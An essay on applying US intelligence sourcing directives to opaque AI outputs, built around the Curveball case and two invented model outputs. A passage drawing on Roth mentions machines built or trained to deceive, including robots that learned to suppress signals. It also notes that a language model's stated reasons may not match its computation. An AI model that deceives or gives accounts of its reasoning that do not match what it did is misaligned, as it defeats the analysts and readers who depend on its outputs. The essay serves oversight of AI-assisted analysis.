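# Describing opaque AI outputs as sources in intelligence products

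## What the sourcing rules ask for, and what an opaque model output is

Finished intelligence is an analytic product that an intelligence agency has reviewed and sent to readers outside the agency. It may be a short assessment for a cabinet secretary, a long estimate of another country's weapons programs, or a map. The material behind it (informants' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images, diplomatic cables) mostly stays with the agencies. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes this as delegation: decision makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile.

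A reader who delegates analysis can't tell from a sentence about what a foreign laboratory has bought whether it rests on an invoice or on third-hand gossip. The analyst who wrote it knows, but often that knowledge doesn't reach the reader. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, includes the source biases an analyst weighed among the things missing from the finished document. Sourcing rules exist to give the reader some of that assessment.

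The American rules grew out of the failures surrounding the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons, one of which relied on Curveball, an informant whom US analysts could not question. Congress responded in 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2024), the act required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, to put someone in charge of the quality of finished intelligence. Products had to be timely, objective and free of political considerations, draw on all available sources, and show proper analytic tradecraft. Two Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) now contain most of the detail. ICD 203 sets the standards for analysis, and ICD 206 sets the rules for describing sources.

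ODNI wrote both directives with reports, documents and people in mind. Analysts now also use AI model outputs, which are often opaque, meaning that the analyst cannot inspect what the output is based on. The directives apply to opaque outputs, but in several places they fit badly.

### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI first issued ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, in October 2007 and replaced it with the present text in January 2015. Under the directive, sourcing information should make analysis more credible and transparent, help readers judge the quality and scope of the sources, and let them find and retrieve those sources.

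A source is broadly defined as an "originator or discrete parcel of data or information" whose material makes up, contributes to, affects or helps to evaluate the basis of an analysis. ODNI's examples include a person, a document, a database, a tweet and a single quotation. AI models are not among them, but the list is open-ended, and on a plain reading an output on which a judgment depends is a source whether or not a human wrote it. The model could also be a source, since the wording allows it to count as the originator and its output as the parcel.

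Sourcing information comes in four forms, and they differ in how binding they are.

| Form | What it contains | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the originator, an identifier for retrieval, title, date and classification | Mandatory whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on it |
| Appended reference citation | Background or further reading that supports no specific judgment, with the reason for including it | Optional |
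| Source descriptor | A short account of what affects the quality or credibility of one source | Belongs in the main text; if it is not there, the endnote must carry it |
| Source summary statement | An account of the strengths, weaknesses and agreement of all the sources taken together | ODNI "strongly" encourages it, the more so as products and sources grow complex |

ODNI deliberately separates the endnote, which lets a reader find the source, from the descriptor, which lets the reader weigh it. A complete endnote does not excuse a missing descriptor. A descriptor may cover accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception (an adversary hiding or planting information), the age of the information and whether it still holds, and the technical elements of collection. ODNI also lists the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias and expertise. Most of this is intuitive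 for a human source. For example, an analyst might write that an informant attended the meeting in question, has reported accurately for three years, and wants a visa.

The summary statement covers the whole set of sources and should identify which ones matter most to the key judgments and which "meaningfully" corroborate or contradict one another. The word "meaningfully" matters because two reports that repeat the same rumor agree without corroborating anything.

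Not every reader gets any of this. Agencies must strip sourcing information from products that they release to the public.

### The standard in ICD 203

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) contains nine tradecraft standards. The first is that a product should properly describe the "quality and credibility of underlying sources, data, and methodologies." It refers analysts to ICD 206 for descriptors and repeats the same list of factors.

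Under ICD 203, products should identify the methods behind their judgments as well as the sources, so an analyst should describe an AI model whether it is called a source or a method. Someone could argue that a model is a tool, like a spreadsheet or a telescope, and needs no source descriptor. That argument has some force under ICD 206 alone, but it makes very little difference under ICD 203. The weakness in the rules is that ODNI supplies a list of factors for describing a source but no comparable list for describing a method.

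Two more of the nine standards bear on model outputs. Under one, analysts should distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. A conclusion that a model generates from many reports already mixes these, and the analyst may be unable to separate them. The other standard covers how analysts express uncertainty and assigns probability ranges to specific terms, so that "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts' confidence is distinct from likelihood and may depend on the quantity and quality of the source material. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

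### Where the directives stand in 2026

Neither directive has a publicly known revision from 2026, but the evidence is limited. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed both in July 2026, under a notice that the community's policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction," but ODNI has archived that site and no longer updates it. The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, gives January 2015 dates for both, and its most recent entry is from March 2025. The known amendments to ICD 203 are technical and concern annual training and the office of the analytic ombuds, who hears complaints about bias and politicization.

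Congress provides better evidence on ICD 203. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed in August, describes a section that would turn ICD 203 from a director's policy into statute. The House committee passed its own version of the annual bill in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). A committee vote does not make a bill law, and the Senate committee's description of the section does not mention ICD 206.

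The newer rules cover AI in general. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, requires agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Agencies must keep data traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Where relevant, they must also design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. That last provision establishes that the older directives apply to AI-assisted analysis, but not how an analyst should comply with them. A watermark does not help much, because it shows the reader that AI was involved but not how far to trust it. ICD 505 also exempts free public AI tools from everything but its risk management framework, provided an agency uses them unmodified and on the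 same terms as the public.

It is unclear how much of ICD 505 survives. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded both the 2024 memorandum whose risk rules ICD 505 incorporates and "associated guidance." But the new memorandum does not name ICD 505, which also rests on statute. The memorandum does order agencies to move quickly, giving them 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. ODNI was already working in March on standards to speed up adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). Analysts will therefore probably see more commercial models before they see new sourcing rules.

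### Two invented outputs

Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. Output A comes from a commercial vendor's image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The vendor runs the classifier on images of 5,000 sites, and it flags one site as a possible undeclared biological production plant, with a score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency receives the location, image, label and score. The vendor does not disclose the training images or the classifier's design.

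The classifier's score of 0.94 measures how strongly the image matches what the program has learned to pick out. An analyst can treat it as a probability only if someone has checked that, among similar sites that score about 0.94, about 94 in 100 really are plants. Without that check, the score doesn't support writing that the site is "very likely" a plant, even though 94 percent falls under that term on ICD 203's scale.

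Output B comes from a language model that an agency uses to answer questions from a large collection of reports. An analyst asks about a certain institute, and the model returns a statement that the institute bought fermentation equipment. The statement is fluent and specific but cites none of the reports. Breweries and drug makers buy fermentation equipment too, so the significance of the purchase depends on details such as the seller, the date and who reported the sale. The statement could restate one good report, combine two reports about different institutes, or match nothing in the collection. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, as Output B does, and that analysts may give them too much weight.

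### Where the rules strain

ODNI applies ICD 206 to agency-nominated types of product that rely mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or publicly available information. A periodic list of sites flagged by a classifier like the one behind Output A might fall outside all three categories. ICD 203 has no such limit, but it only partly fills the gap because the detailed rules on citations and descriptors are in ICD 206.

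The endnote must name the source's originator, author, producer or owner, and include an identifier that leads unambiguously to the source. For Output A, the vendor owns the classifier, but someone else may have taken the picture. For Output B, an identifier for the model would not retrieve the answer, because the same question can produce a different sentence the next day. ODNI also prefers that analysts cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. For Output B, that would be the underlying report, if the analyst can find it.

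Of the sourcing rules, the one on descriptors fits model outputs worst. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must derive the descriptor from the source document, and if they change it substantially they must mark the change and give a reason. This is sensible for human sources, because the officer who handles an informant knows things the analyst does not, and the rule discourages analysts from presenting a doubtful informant as a good one. With a model output, the source document may contain nothing from which to derive a descriptor. Output A comes with a label and a number, and Output B with a sentence. An analyst who copies either faithfully will comply with the directive but give the reader almost no information about the source.

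To get around this, the analyst may add what others have learned about the model, provided the product marks and explains the addition. ODNI also lets analysts write their own descriptors for publicly available information that did not come through one of the community's own open-source reports. That permission probably does not cover a result bought under contract from a vendor, such as Output A, because it is neither public nor an ordinary intelligence report.

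The factors have to be reinterpreted for a model. "Access" usually means that an informant was in a position to know, but for a model it has to mean the data the model received. "Motivation" has no obvious meaning for a classifier, though the company selling it has motives. "Deception" applies more easily, since an adversary can disguise a building or plant a false report and the model will process either one like any other input.

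Under section D.3.a(7) of ICD 206, when the standard endnote elements do not adequately fit a "unique or emergent" type of source, agencies must identify it to the responsible authority within ODNI. That authority then considers whether to develop guidance with the agencies and publish it as a formal standard. ODNI has one public standard attached to ICD 206, ICS 206-01 of December 2024, which covers open-source and commercially available information. Neither public list of directives shows a standard for model outputs. Section D.3.a(7) also applies only to the endnote elements, not the descriptor, and it doesn't help an analyst who must finish a product before any guidance is issued.

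One article in The Cipher Brief lists the sourcing and validation of AI-assisted analysis among the practical questions that agencies now face. An opinion piece in the same publication argues that the standards should also cover the data fed to a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. Its author grants that ICD 505 was meant to close this gap but thinks much work remains. The texts seem to support this view, although requiring more disclosures would not help where nobody knows the required facts.

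When a source is dynamic, ephemeral or outside an agency's systematic storage, ODNI's 2015 rules require the agency to preserve a record of it for at least a year. For products with a stated time horizon, the period is that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. One of ODNI's examples is the transcript of a chat session, so the provision fits model outputs well, although ODNI is unlikely to have planned for them. An analyst who relies on Output B should therefore save the question and the answer. This record is useful because it preserves what the model produced, but it doesn't show what the answer was based on.

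### Three causes of opacity

Analysts often call a model a black box without explaining further. The phrase covers three situations, and the analyst's options differ in each.

In some cases a vendor or partner withholds the basis for a model's output. The training data, test results or list of inputs exist and could be shared, but commercial secrecy or an agreement with a foreign service prevents this. The remedy is to negotiate a contract clause, a visit by cleared staff, or answers to specific questions from the vendor. The reader should know if the vendor or partner refuses.

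In other cases nobody recorded the basis. Some model providers offer zero data retention. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that under this arrangement the provider does not store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that vary by provider. A customer may have good security reasons to want this, but if the customer keeps no log either, no record of the exchange remains. Robinson is writing about a Justice Department memorandum on companies, but government has the same problem. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which create no records of their dealings with AI effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Negotiation cannot recover a missing log, and if the analyst runs the question again, the new output does not show how the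 old one was produced.

The remaining cause is that people cannot interpret the basis even with full access to it. A modern classifier or language model computes its result from a vast number of numerical settings, which are adjusted during training rather than chosen individually by a person. An agency could hold every setting, every training image and a complete log, and still be unable to explain why this site scored 0.94 and its neighbor 0.31. Asking a language model for its reasons produces more text, which may not match the computation behind the answer. The agency can test the model on cases where it already knows the truth, but it would learn how often the model is right and much less about why.

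A single output can be opaque for more than one reason. The vendor withholds part of the basis of Output A, and even if the vendor disclosed it, the classifier might still be impossible to interpret. An analyst may not need a vendor's permission to examine the basis of Output B. If the agency's system logged which reports the model drew on, the analyst can read them and may be able to cite them directly, even though nobody can explain how the model composed its sentence. If the system kept no log, the analyst has to search the collection for a report that supports the statement, and finding one would not prove that the model had used it.

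## Curveball: how a source that analysts could not question was described

An analyst who has Output B but no log is in much the same position as the American analysts who assessed Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 war. Their main source, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer living in Germany. They had many detailed statements from him but could not ask him how he knew.

Curveball flew to Munich in November 1999, applied for asylum, and then told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had helped build germ-weapon plants on trucks. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry, traces his claims through the US agencies. In December 2000 their analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In an October 2002 National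 Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the agencies, they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the trucks to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq and found no evidence that it had owned or was developing such vehicles.

The commission interviewed neither Curveball nor his German handlers, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The newspaper spoke to five senior BND officials, but they were anonymous and had their service's reputation to protect.

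### What access the Americans had

No US analyst interviewed Curveball before the war. One American, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA (a "detailee"), met him in May 2000. The CIA first interviewed him in March 2004, a year after the invasion.

The detailee hardly interviewed Curveball when they met in May 2000. US officials understood that Curveball had been present at an accident that killed several of his coworkers, and the detailee wanted to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive. According to the newspaper, the detailee was a doctor whom the BND introduced as a German, and he kept silent because he was not fluent in German. He noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English.

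The English mattered because the BND had given Curveball's lack of it as one reason US officials could not meet him. The BND also said that he hated Americans. After the war, his mother told CIA investigators that he loved them, and showed them a bedroom full of posters of American rock stars. His English gave US officials grounds in 2000 to doubt at least one of the BND's reasons for refusing access, but the refusal stood for almost four more years. In autumn 2002 the BND let CIA analysts send written questions. When the CIA asked for transcripts of the original conversations, the BND refused, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents on the case.

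The analysts read reports that were several steps removed from Curveball's own words. He spoke Arabic and some English, and later some German. The BND wrote summaries in German. Officers of the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's arm for collecting intelligence from people, translated these into English and wrote their own summaries, which went to WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis. A CIA analyst admitted in an interview for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that the translation led to misunderstandings. Curveball's reports all came through this one channel. The commission counted almost 100 of them between January 2000 and September 2001, and the Senate committee received 112.

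The difference between what Curveball had seen and what he had heard disappeared somewhere along this channel. The commission understood him to have claimed that he was at the site during the 1998 accident. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had only heard rumors of it. They also said he had visited just one of the six sites he named and knew about the others second-hand.

Even the Americans who handled the reports were unsure what was in them. In December 2003 the Defense HUMINT officer responsible for them wrote to the Senate committee that Curveball had never claimed that his project made biological agents. The service withdrew the statement a month later, and the officer explained that he had misread some of the reports. But the BND officials later told the newspaper much the same thing, that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else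 do so. It is still not settled what he claimed or what he knew.

### A service that called itself a conduit

Vetting a source means checking that he has the access he claims, is reliable and is not under hostile control. Defense HUMINT did none of this for Curveball. One of its officials told the commission's staff that the service was just a "conduit" for his reporting. Defense HUMINT regarded validation as the analysts' job and considered the source validated if they believed his information.

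This reasoning is circular. The analysts assumed the collection service had looked into Curveball, while the service waited for the analysts to tell it whether he was any good. Analysts can check whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and compatible with the access a source claims, but a well-read liar can pass all of those tests. Only the people who run or receive the source can find out whether he really held the job he describes, or what he wants in return.

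The commission accepted that vetting is difficult without access to the source, but pointed out that the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's own informants, routinely tries to vet other services' sources. It is hard to say how much trying to vet Curveball would have achieved. Some of the evidence that exposed him, such as his personnel file in Baghdad, was unavailable before the invasion, but other evidence was available by 2001, including his fluent English and satellite images of the site where he said he had worked.

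In February 2003, CIA officers raised the concern that nobody had vetted Curveball. A division chief at Defense HUMINT, which had no duty to check the source, wrote that he was "shocked" at the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. The detailee told the Senate committee that Curveball's case officer seemed to have "fallen in love with his asset."

### What "credible" meant

In the estimate, analysts described Curveball as "an Iraqi defector deemed credible" by the intelligence community. According to the commission, they apparently meant only that his reporting was technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have taken the phrase to mean that Curveball himself was trustworthy.

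Intelligence services distinguish between reliability, which is how far a source can be trusted in general, judging by its record, and credibility, which is how likely a particular piece of information is to be true, whoever supplied it. The analysts had some basis for calling the trucks feasible but much less for vouching for Curveball. By calling the defector "credible", they appeared to do both.

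The estimate also did not mention that US intelligence had never had direct access to him, or that the BND was finding him hard to manage. CIA analysts knew both. In early 2001 the agency learned that the BND considered him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's MI6, sent the CIA a mixed assessment, and an honest description of him would have included both sides of it. The service was inclined to believe much of his reporting because of its technical detail, but it was not convinced that he was wholly reliable and thought some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

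The other agencies behind the estimate knew less about Curveball because the CIA did not share its operational messages about him with their analysts. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that he had not heard about Curveball's possible drinking problem. Several agencies therefore agreed to the word "credible" while having different information about him.

The commission thought policymakers might have believed Curveball even with a better description of him, but they would at least have known the risk they were taking.

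### How one source became several

The estimate's authors attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. Strictly speaking this was true. Besides Curveball's 100 or so detailed reports, they had one report each from three other people:

- An asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological weapons. He took this back in October 2003.
- A source associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, described mobile laboratories. Defense HUMINT had already declared him a fabricator, but it never recalled his report. The Senate committee also noted that the report concerned research laboratories, not production plants.
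- A further source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

A State Department analyst told the committee that, without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy components for one.

The phrase misled people inside the system as well as readers outside it. When the detailee voiced his doubts, a CIA analyst told him not to worry because there were multiple sources, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. BND officials say their American colleagues gave them the same assurance many times. The head of the CIA's European division, who heard in 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the case and could not imagine that Curveball was "it." The commission also observed that repeated items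 on one topic in the President's Daily Brief look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

The estimate also contained figures that depended on Curveball. Analysts calculated that seven working plants could match Iraq's entire output from before the 1991 Gulf War in roughly 14 to 26 weeks. Curveball claimed to have seen only one of the seven.

### Evidence that could only count in his favor

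Curveball said that trucks drove in and out of a warehouse at Djerf al-Naddaf, near Baghdad. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route. CIA analysts "set that information aside" because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which seemed plausible. They also speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. Iraq had a long record of such deception, but the analysts had no evidence that it had done so here. The speculation allowed them to keep the whole of Curveball's story.

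Analysts treated more favorable imagery differently. Curveball had named places where the plants were kept, and satellite images showed buildings there that matched his descriptions. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this had looked like corroboration, although the images showed no sign of the plants themselves. The existence of a building supports the claim that an informant has seen it or heard of it, but provides very little evidence of what goes on inside.

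UN inspectors visited Djerf al-Naddaf on February 8, 2003, three days after Powell's speech. They found a solid six-foot wall around most of the building and no doors where Curveball had described them. Samples from the floor and walls tested negative for biological agents, but the invasion went ahead the following month.

In a memorandum of December 20, 2002, an executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director listed the reasons for believing Curveball. One was that US contractors had confirmed or replicated his design "(it works)". Leitenberg (2006) concluded in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* that the contractors had apparently built nothing. Graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had drawn a set of trucks, but nobody had built a mock-up or produced an agent or even a harmless substitute.

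Leitenberg also concluded that the artists followed specifications from CIA staff and the contractor about the equipment such a plant would need, rather than a detailed description from Curveball. The Los Angeles Times reported that CIA artists worked from Curveball's own crude sketches, so the origin of the drawings is uncertain. If Leitenberg is right, the CIA treated its own idea of a mobile plant as support for Curveball's account. Even a working plant built exactly to Curveball's design would have shown only that such a plant was possible, not that Iraq had one.

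### Who was warned

By the end of 2002 several officers in the Directorate of Operations no longer trusted Curveball. Whether their doubts reached the CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, is still disputed. The commission did not name the officers, but Prados identifies the two main ones as Tyler Drumheller, the head of the European division, and his aide Margaret Henoch.

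| When | What the operations officers recall | What Tenet and McLaughlin say |
|---|---|---|
| Late September or early October 2002 | Over lunch, a BND representative told Drumheller that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. Drumheller says that he passed this on to three CIA offices. | Both deny that anyone told them of BND doubts at that time. Tenet adds that the representative later denied calling Curveball a fabricator. |
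| December 19, 2002 | At a meeting called by McLaughlin's executive assistant, Henoch argued that nobody had adequately vetted Curveball and that the CIA should not rely on him. | McLaughlin does not recall any such meeting and says that he received no written summary. |
| Late January 2003 | Drumheller says that he warned McLaughlin in person, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." | McLaughlin does not remember the conversation, and his official calendar has no entry for it. |
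| February 4, 2003 | Drumheller says that he told Tenet by telephone, around midnight, that the German reporting had problems. | Tenet says that he called earlier in the evening, to get a telephone number, and that they did not discuss Curveball. |

Some evidence supports Drumheller's account. Henoch and James Pavitt, then head of the Directorate of Operations, remembered him describing the January conversation with McLaughlin. Another officer recalled Drumheller raising the problem with Powell's speech and emailed one of McLaughlin's aides about it.

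McLaughlin replies that the officers passed up many chances to press their case, both before and after the speech. Tenet, for his part, complains that he never saw a letter the president of the BND wrote to him in December 2002, again refusing direct access to Curveball. He says it went to Drumheller. Both sides argued their case in public as soon as the commission reported, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence report sparks CIA feud* (2005). Two years later Tenet expressed "great regret" over Powell's speech but still denied misleading Powell, according to ABC News' *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion* (2007).

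The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard them in full. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them to Powell. It also noted that the criticism became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. Henoch says she told the December meeting plainly not to rely on Curveball. In her email beforehand, she was milder, granting that he had some access and saying he had perhaps been "embellishing, a bit." In a memorandum the day after the meeting, the executive assistant began with the reasons for believing him and noted only further down that "legitimate questions" remained and that the BND might be lowering its opinion of him.

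The detailee put his own concerns in writing on February 4, the day before the speech. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq weapons task force answered that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, but added that they owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning." The Los Angeles Times found no sign that anyone sent a warning.

After the war, investigators in Iraq learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began, and that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. For months, CIA managers were still unwilling to reject his account, partly because they hoped to interview him first. When an officer finally interviewed him in March 2004, Curveball could not explain the wall. In May the CIA sent everyone who had received his reports a recall notice, which formally withdrew them. Tracing all the reports took more than a month.

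Analysts already believed that Iraq was hiding a weapons program, and this led them to accept one man's word as enough for "high confidence." The commission blamed the error more on this belief than on the way analysts described Curveball. A more careful source description would have exposed how thin the evidence was, but it could not have made the analysts more skeptical.

### Where a model resembles Curveball

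An analyst who receives Output A is about as far from the underlying evidence as WINPAC was from Curveball. The vendor chooses the images, the classifier scores them, other software turns the scores into labels, and someone at the agency loads the results into a database. A qualification can be lost at any of these steps, just as the difference between witnessing an accident and hearing about one was lost between Munich and Washington.

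Detail is an even weaker sign of truth in a model's output than it was in Curveball's reports. A human fabricator has to invent details and keep them consistent through months of questioning, which is why analysts found Curveball's technical descriptions persuasive. A language model produces detail without that effort, and Output B could be just as specific about a purchase that never took place. Checking the details in public sources may not help. According to the Los Angeles Times, the chief analyst on the case said in a CIA meeting that she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet, and an operations officer shouted back that Curveball had got them there too. The same objection applies to a language model that learned from much of the public internet.

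The conduit problem could recur almost unchanged with an AI model. The vendor can hold its customers responsible for judging the results, the office that manages the contract can see itself as only delivering those results, and the analyst can assume that someone tested the model before the agency paid for it. Each position is understandable, but if all three parties hold theirs, nobody vets the model.

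Warnings could also weaken in the same way. Suppose an engineer at the vendor knows that the classifier often mistakes breweries for weapons plants. The contract office might receive this as one line in a long test report, and the analyst might receive only a general caution about accuracy. The reader of the finished product might never hear about the problem.

### Where the comparison fails

The most useful difference between a model and Curveball is that an agency can usually question the model. The CIA needed four years to get an interview with Curveball, and its officer concluded after about a week of interviewing that he was lying. An agency can test a model on thousands of questions whose answers it already knows, without the fatigue or suspicion this would cause in a human source. Some American judges have considered it impossible or impractical to confront a machine in court, but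 Welton (2024) disagrees and works out how a defendant could do it.

Because testing a classifier is much easier, a vendor who forbids it is harder to excuse than the BND. The BND had a source to protect, and CIA officers believed that Iraq would kill his family if his identity came out. A vendor may have trade secrets to protect, but a customer can run test images through a classifier without learning how it was built.

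Questioning a model is still unlike questioning a person. When the CIA officer showed him the images of the wall, Curveball mumbled, suggested that someone had doctored them, and eventually stopped talking. An experienced interviewer can learn from such reactions. A classifier has no comparable behavior, and a language model asked about a contradiction may just generate another fluent answer.

Curveball also differs from a model in motive. CIA officials concluded that he wanted asylum, and he largely stopped cooperating after he got it. A model has no such motive, but its output can still have the problems that make people unreliable. In *Machine Testimony*, Roth (2017) examines how machine evidence misleads courts, and her analysis applies well to intelligence. Lawyers distrust second-hand human statements because the speaker may be insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken about what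 he perceived. Roth identifies three corresponding dangers in machines, none of which requires an intention to lie.

She calls one of them falsehood by design. People can build a machine to give false results, as Volkswagen engineers did with software that reported misleading emissions during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to deceive through training. Roth cites an experiment in which robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led the others to it. For Output A, the motive to look for is the vendor's, since a company whose customers want discoveries has a reason to set its classifier to flag sites generously.

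Another danger is inarticulateness, when a result is correct in its own terms but the reader takes it to mean something else. Roth imagines a witness who says he is "damn sure" and means about 80 percent, while the jury thinks he means 99. Output A's score of 0.94 is easy to misunderstand in the same way, as was the word "credible" in the 2002 estimate, although people wrote that estimate.

The remaining danger is analytical error, which can come from bad code, a programmer's assumptions or the training examples. Roth describes a hypothetical surveillance system that learns from 300 street encounters that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal. The rule might fit those 300 encounters and fail elsewhere. If the vendor of Output A trained its classifier on too few breweries, the program could make a similar mistake without anyone intending it.

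Roth argues that a source needs testing whenever the value of its statement depends on its credibility, even if it cannot lie. An analyst therefore has to ask about the vendor's motives, and for the model ask instead about its training data and what its scores mean. Curveball also showed warning signs that a model does not, such as the hangover and the missed meetings. In the later *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth warns that algorithmic tools can look more reliable than they are because they seem objective and nobody can see inside them.

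Legal scholars Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn would drop the comparison with witnesses and have courts examine the process that produced a result. Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court* (2019) explains their view that evidence law relies too heavily on the witness, a focus that made sense when individuals produced most evidence. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a response to their article, supports direct scrutiny of standardized processes but rejects the conclusion that courtroom safeguards are then a waste of time. The process view is useful for intelligence work because a classifier applies one procedure to thousands of sites, and its error rate is more informative than any single answer. But a reader given one flagged site still has to decide whether to believe the result, and ICD 203 requires the analyst to describe both source and method regardless.

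An AI system's errors can also spread more widely than Curveball's did. His fabrications appeared in many products, but they all concerned one weapons program in one country. If Output A's classifier confuses breweries with weapons plants, it may do so at every brewery among the 5,000 sites, and for any other customer who buys it. A language model used throughout an agency could introduce the same kind of mistake into assessments of trade, missiles and elections, even if the analysts writing them never speak to one another. However, a regular error is easier to detect than a single lie, provided someone compares the results with known cases.

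Finally, Curveball was the same person when he failed to explain the wall in 2004 as when the BND debriefed him in 2000, so what the CIA learned about him applied to everything he had reported. But a vendor can replace a model overnight and keep its name. An analyst who tests the model in March may be testing a different program from the one that produced an output in January, and a good result would then be no reason to trust the earlier output.

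## Deciding what the source is and tracing where the output came from

An analyst who wants to use a model's output first has to decide whether the endnote should name the model itself or a report or image that the model flagged. The choice determines what a reader can look up and what the source descriptor has to describe.

### Source, method or finding aid

Some models work as finding aids, like a library catalog. If a judgment depends on an invoice the analyst has read, the endnote should name the invoice, and it doesn't matter much to the reader that a model found it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, uses AI partly in this way. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's Maven program directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity, which they can examine for themselves.

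The argument for calling a model a method is that ICD 203 covers methodologies as well as sources. When an agency runs its own classifier on its own satellite image, the image is the evidence and the classifier is a way of analyzing it, like a statistical test. Calling the classifier a method keeps the reader's attention on the evidence and avoids presenting a program that has observed nothing as a witness. But an analyst should be able to explain a method, and a colleague should be able to repeat it. Neither is possible with Output A, because the vendor runs the classifier and does not disclose its design.

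A model can be called a source because ODNI defines the word broadly. If a judgment would be unsupported without the model's output, the reader is relying on that output. Some products now consist almost entirely of AI output. Breaking Defense reported that NGA uses the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) for AI products that go out without human involvement, as described by Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director. ODNI's 2024 standard for citing open-source and commercial information also covers AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network.

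When a judgment depends on a model's output, leaving the model out of the endnotes would hide that weakness. One objection is that calling a model a "source" implies credibility that hasn't been shown, and that a product could count a report and a model's paraphrase of it as two sources. The 2002 Iraq estimate shows how misleading that kind of counting can be, but citing the report and dropping the paraphrase avoids the problem.

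In most cases, the analyst can classify the model's role by imagining that its output is deleted and only the material they have opened and read themselves remains. If that material still supports the judgment, the model was a finding aid. If it does not, the model is a source, unless the analyst can explain and repeat what the model did to evidence that the reader can retrieve, which makes it a method. The answer applies to only one sentence of the product at a time, because the same language model can find a good report for one paragraph and supply an unsupported claim for the next. When the choice between source and method is unclear, "source" is safer because the analyst can then work from ODNI's list of descriptor factors.

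### When the model leads to a document

If Output B had come with a report number, and the analyst had opened the report and found a description of the purchase, the report would be the source. But if the report only summarized a shipping record that the agency also held, the endnote should name the shipping record, because ODNI prefers the most original usable source.

The technical format in ODNI's *Source Citations* exists partly so that collectors can see how often analysts use what they gather. An endnote that named only a model would not give them that feedback.

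The model still matters because it may have missed relevant documents. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles mentioning the "Spanish plume," a weather pattern. An earlier systematic search had found 102, but the best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. When two of the tools searched again with a university library login, one found 82 instead of 42 and the other found 79 instead of 15. Limited access therefore caused most of the misses. An agency's search tool will have the same trouble with a restricted database, or with old reports that exist only as scanned images.

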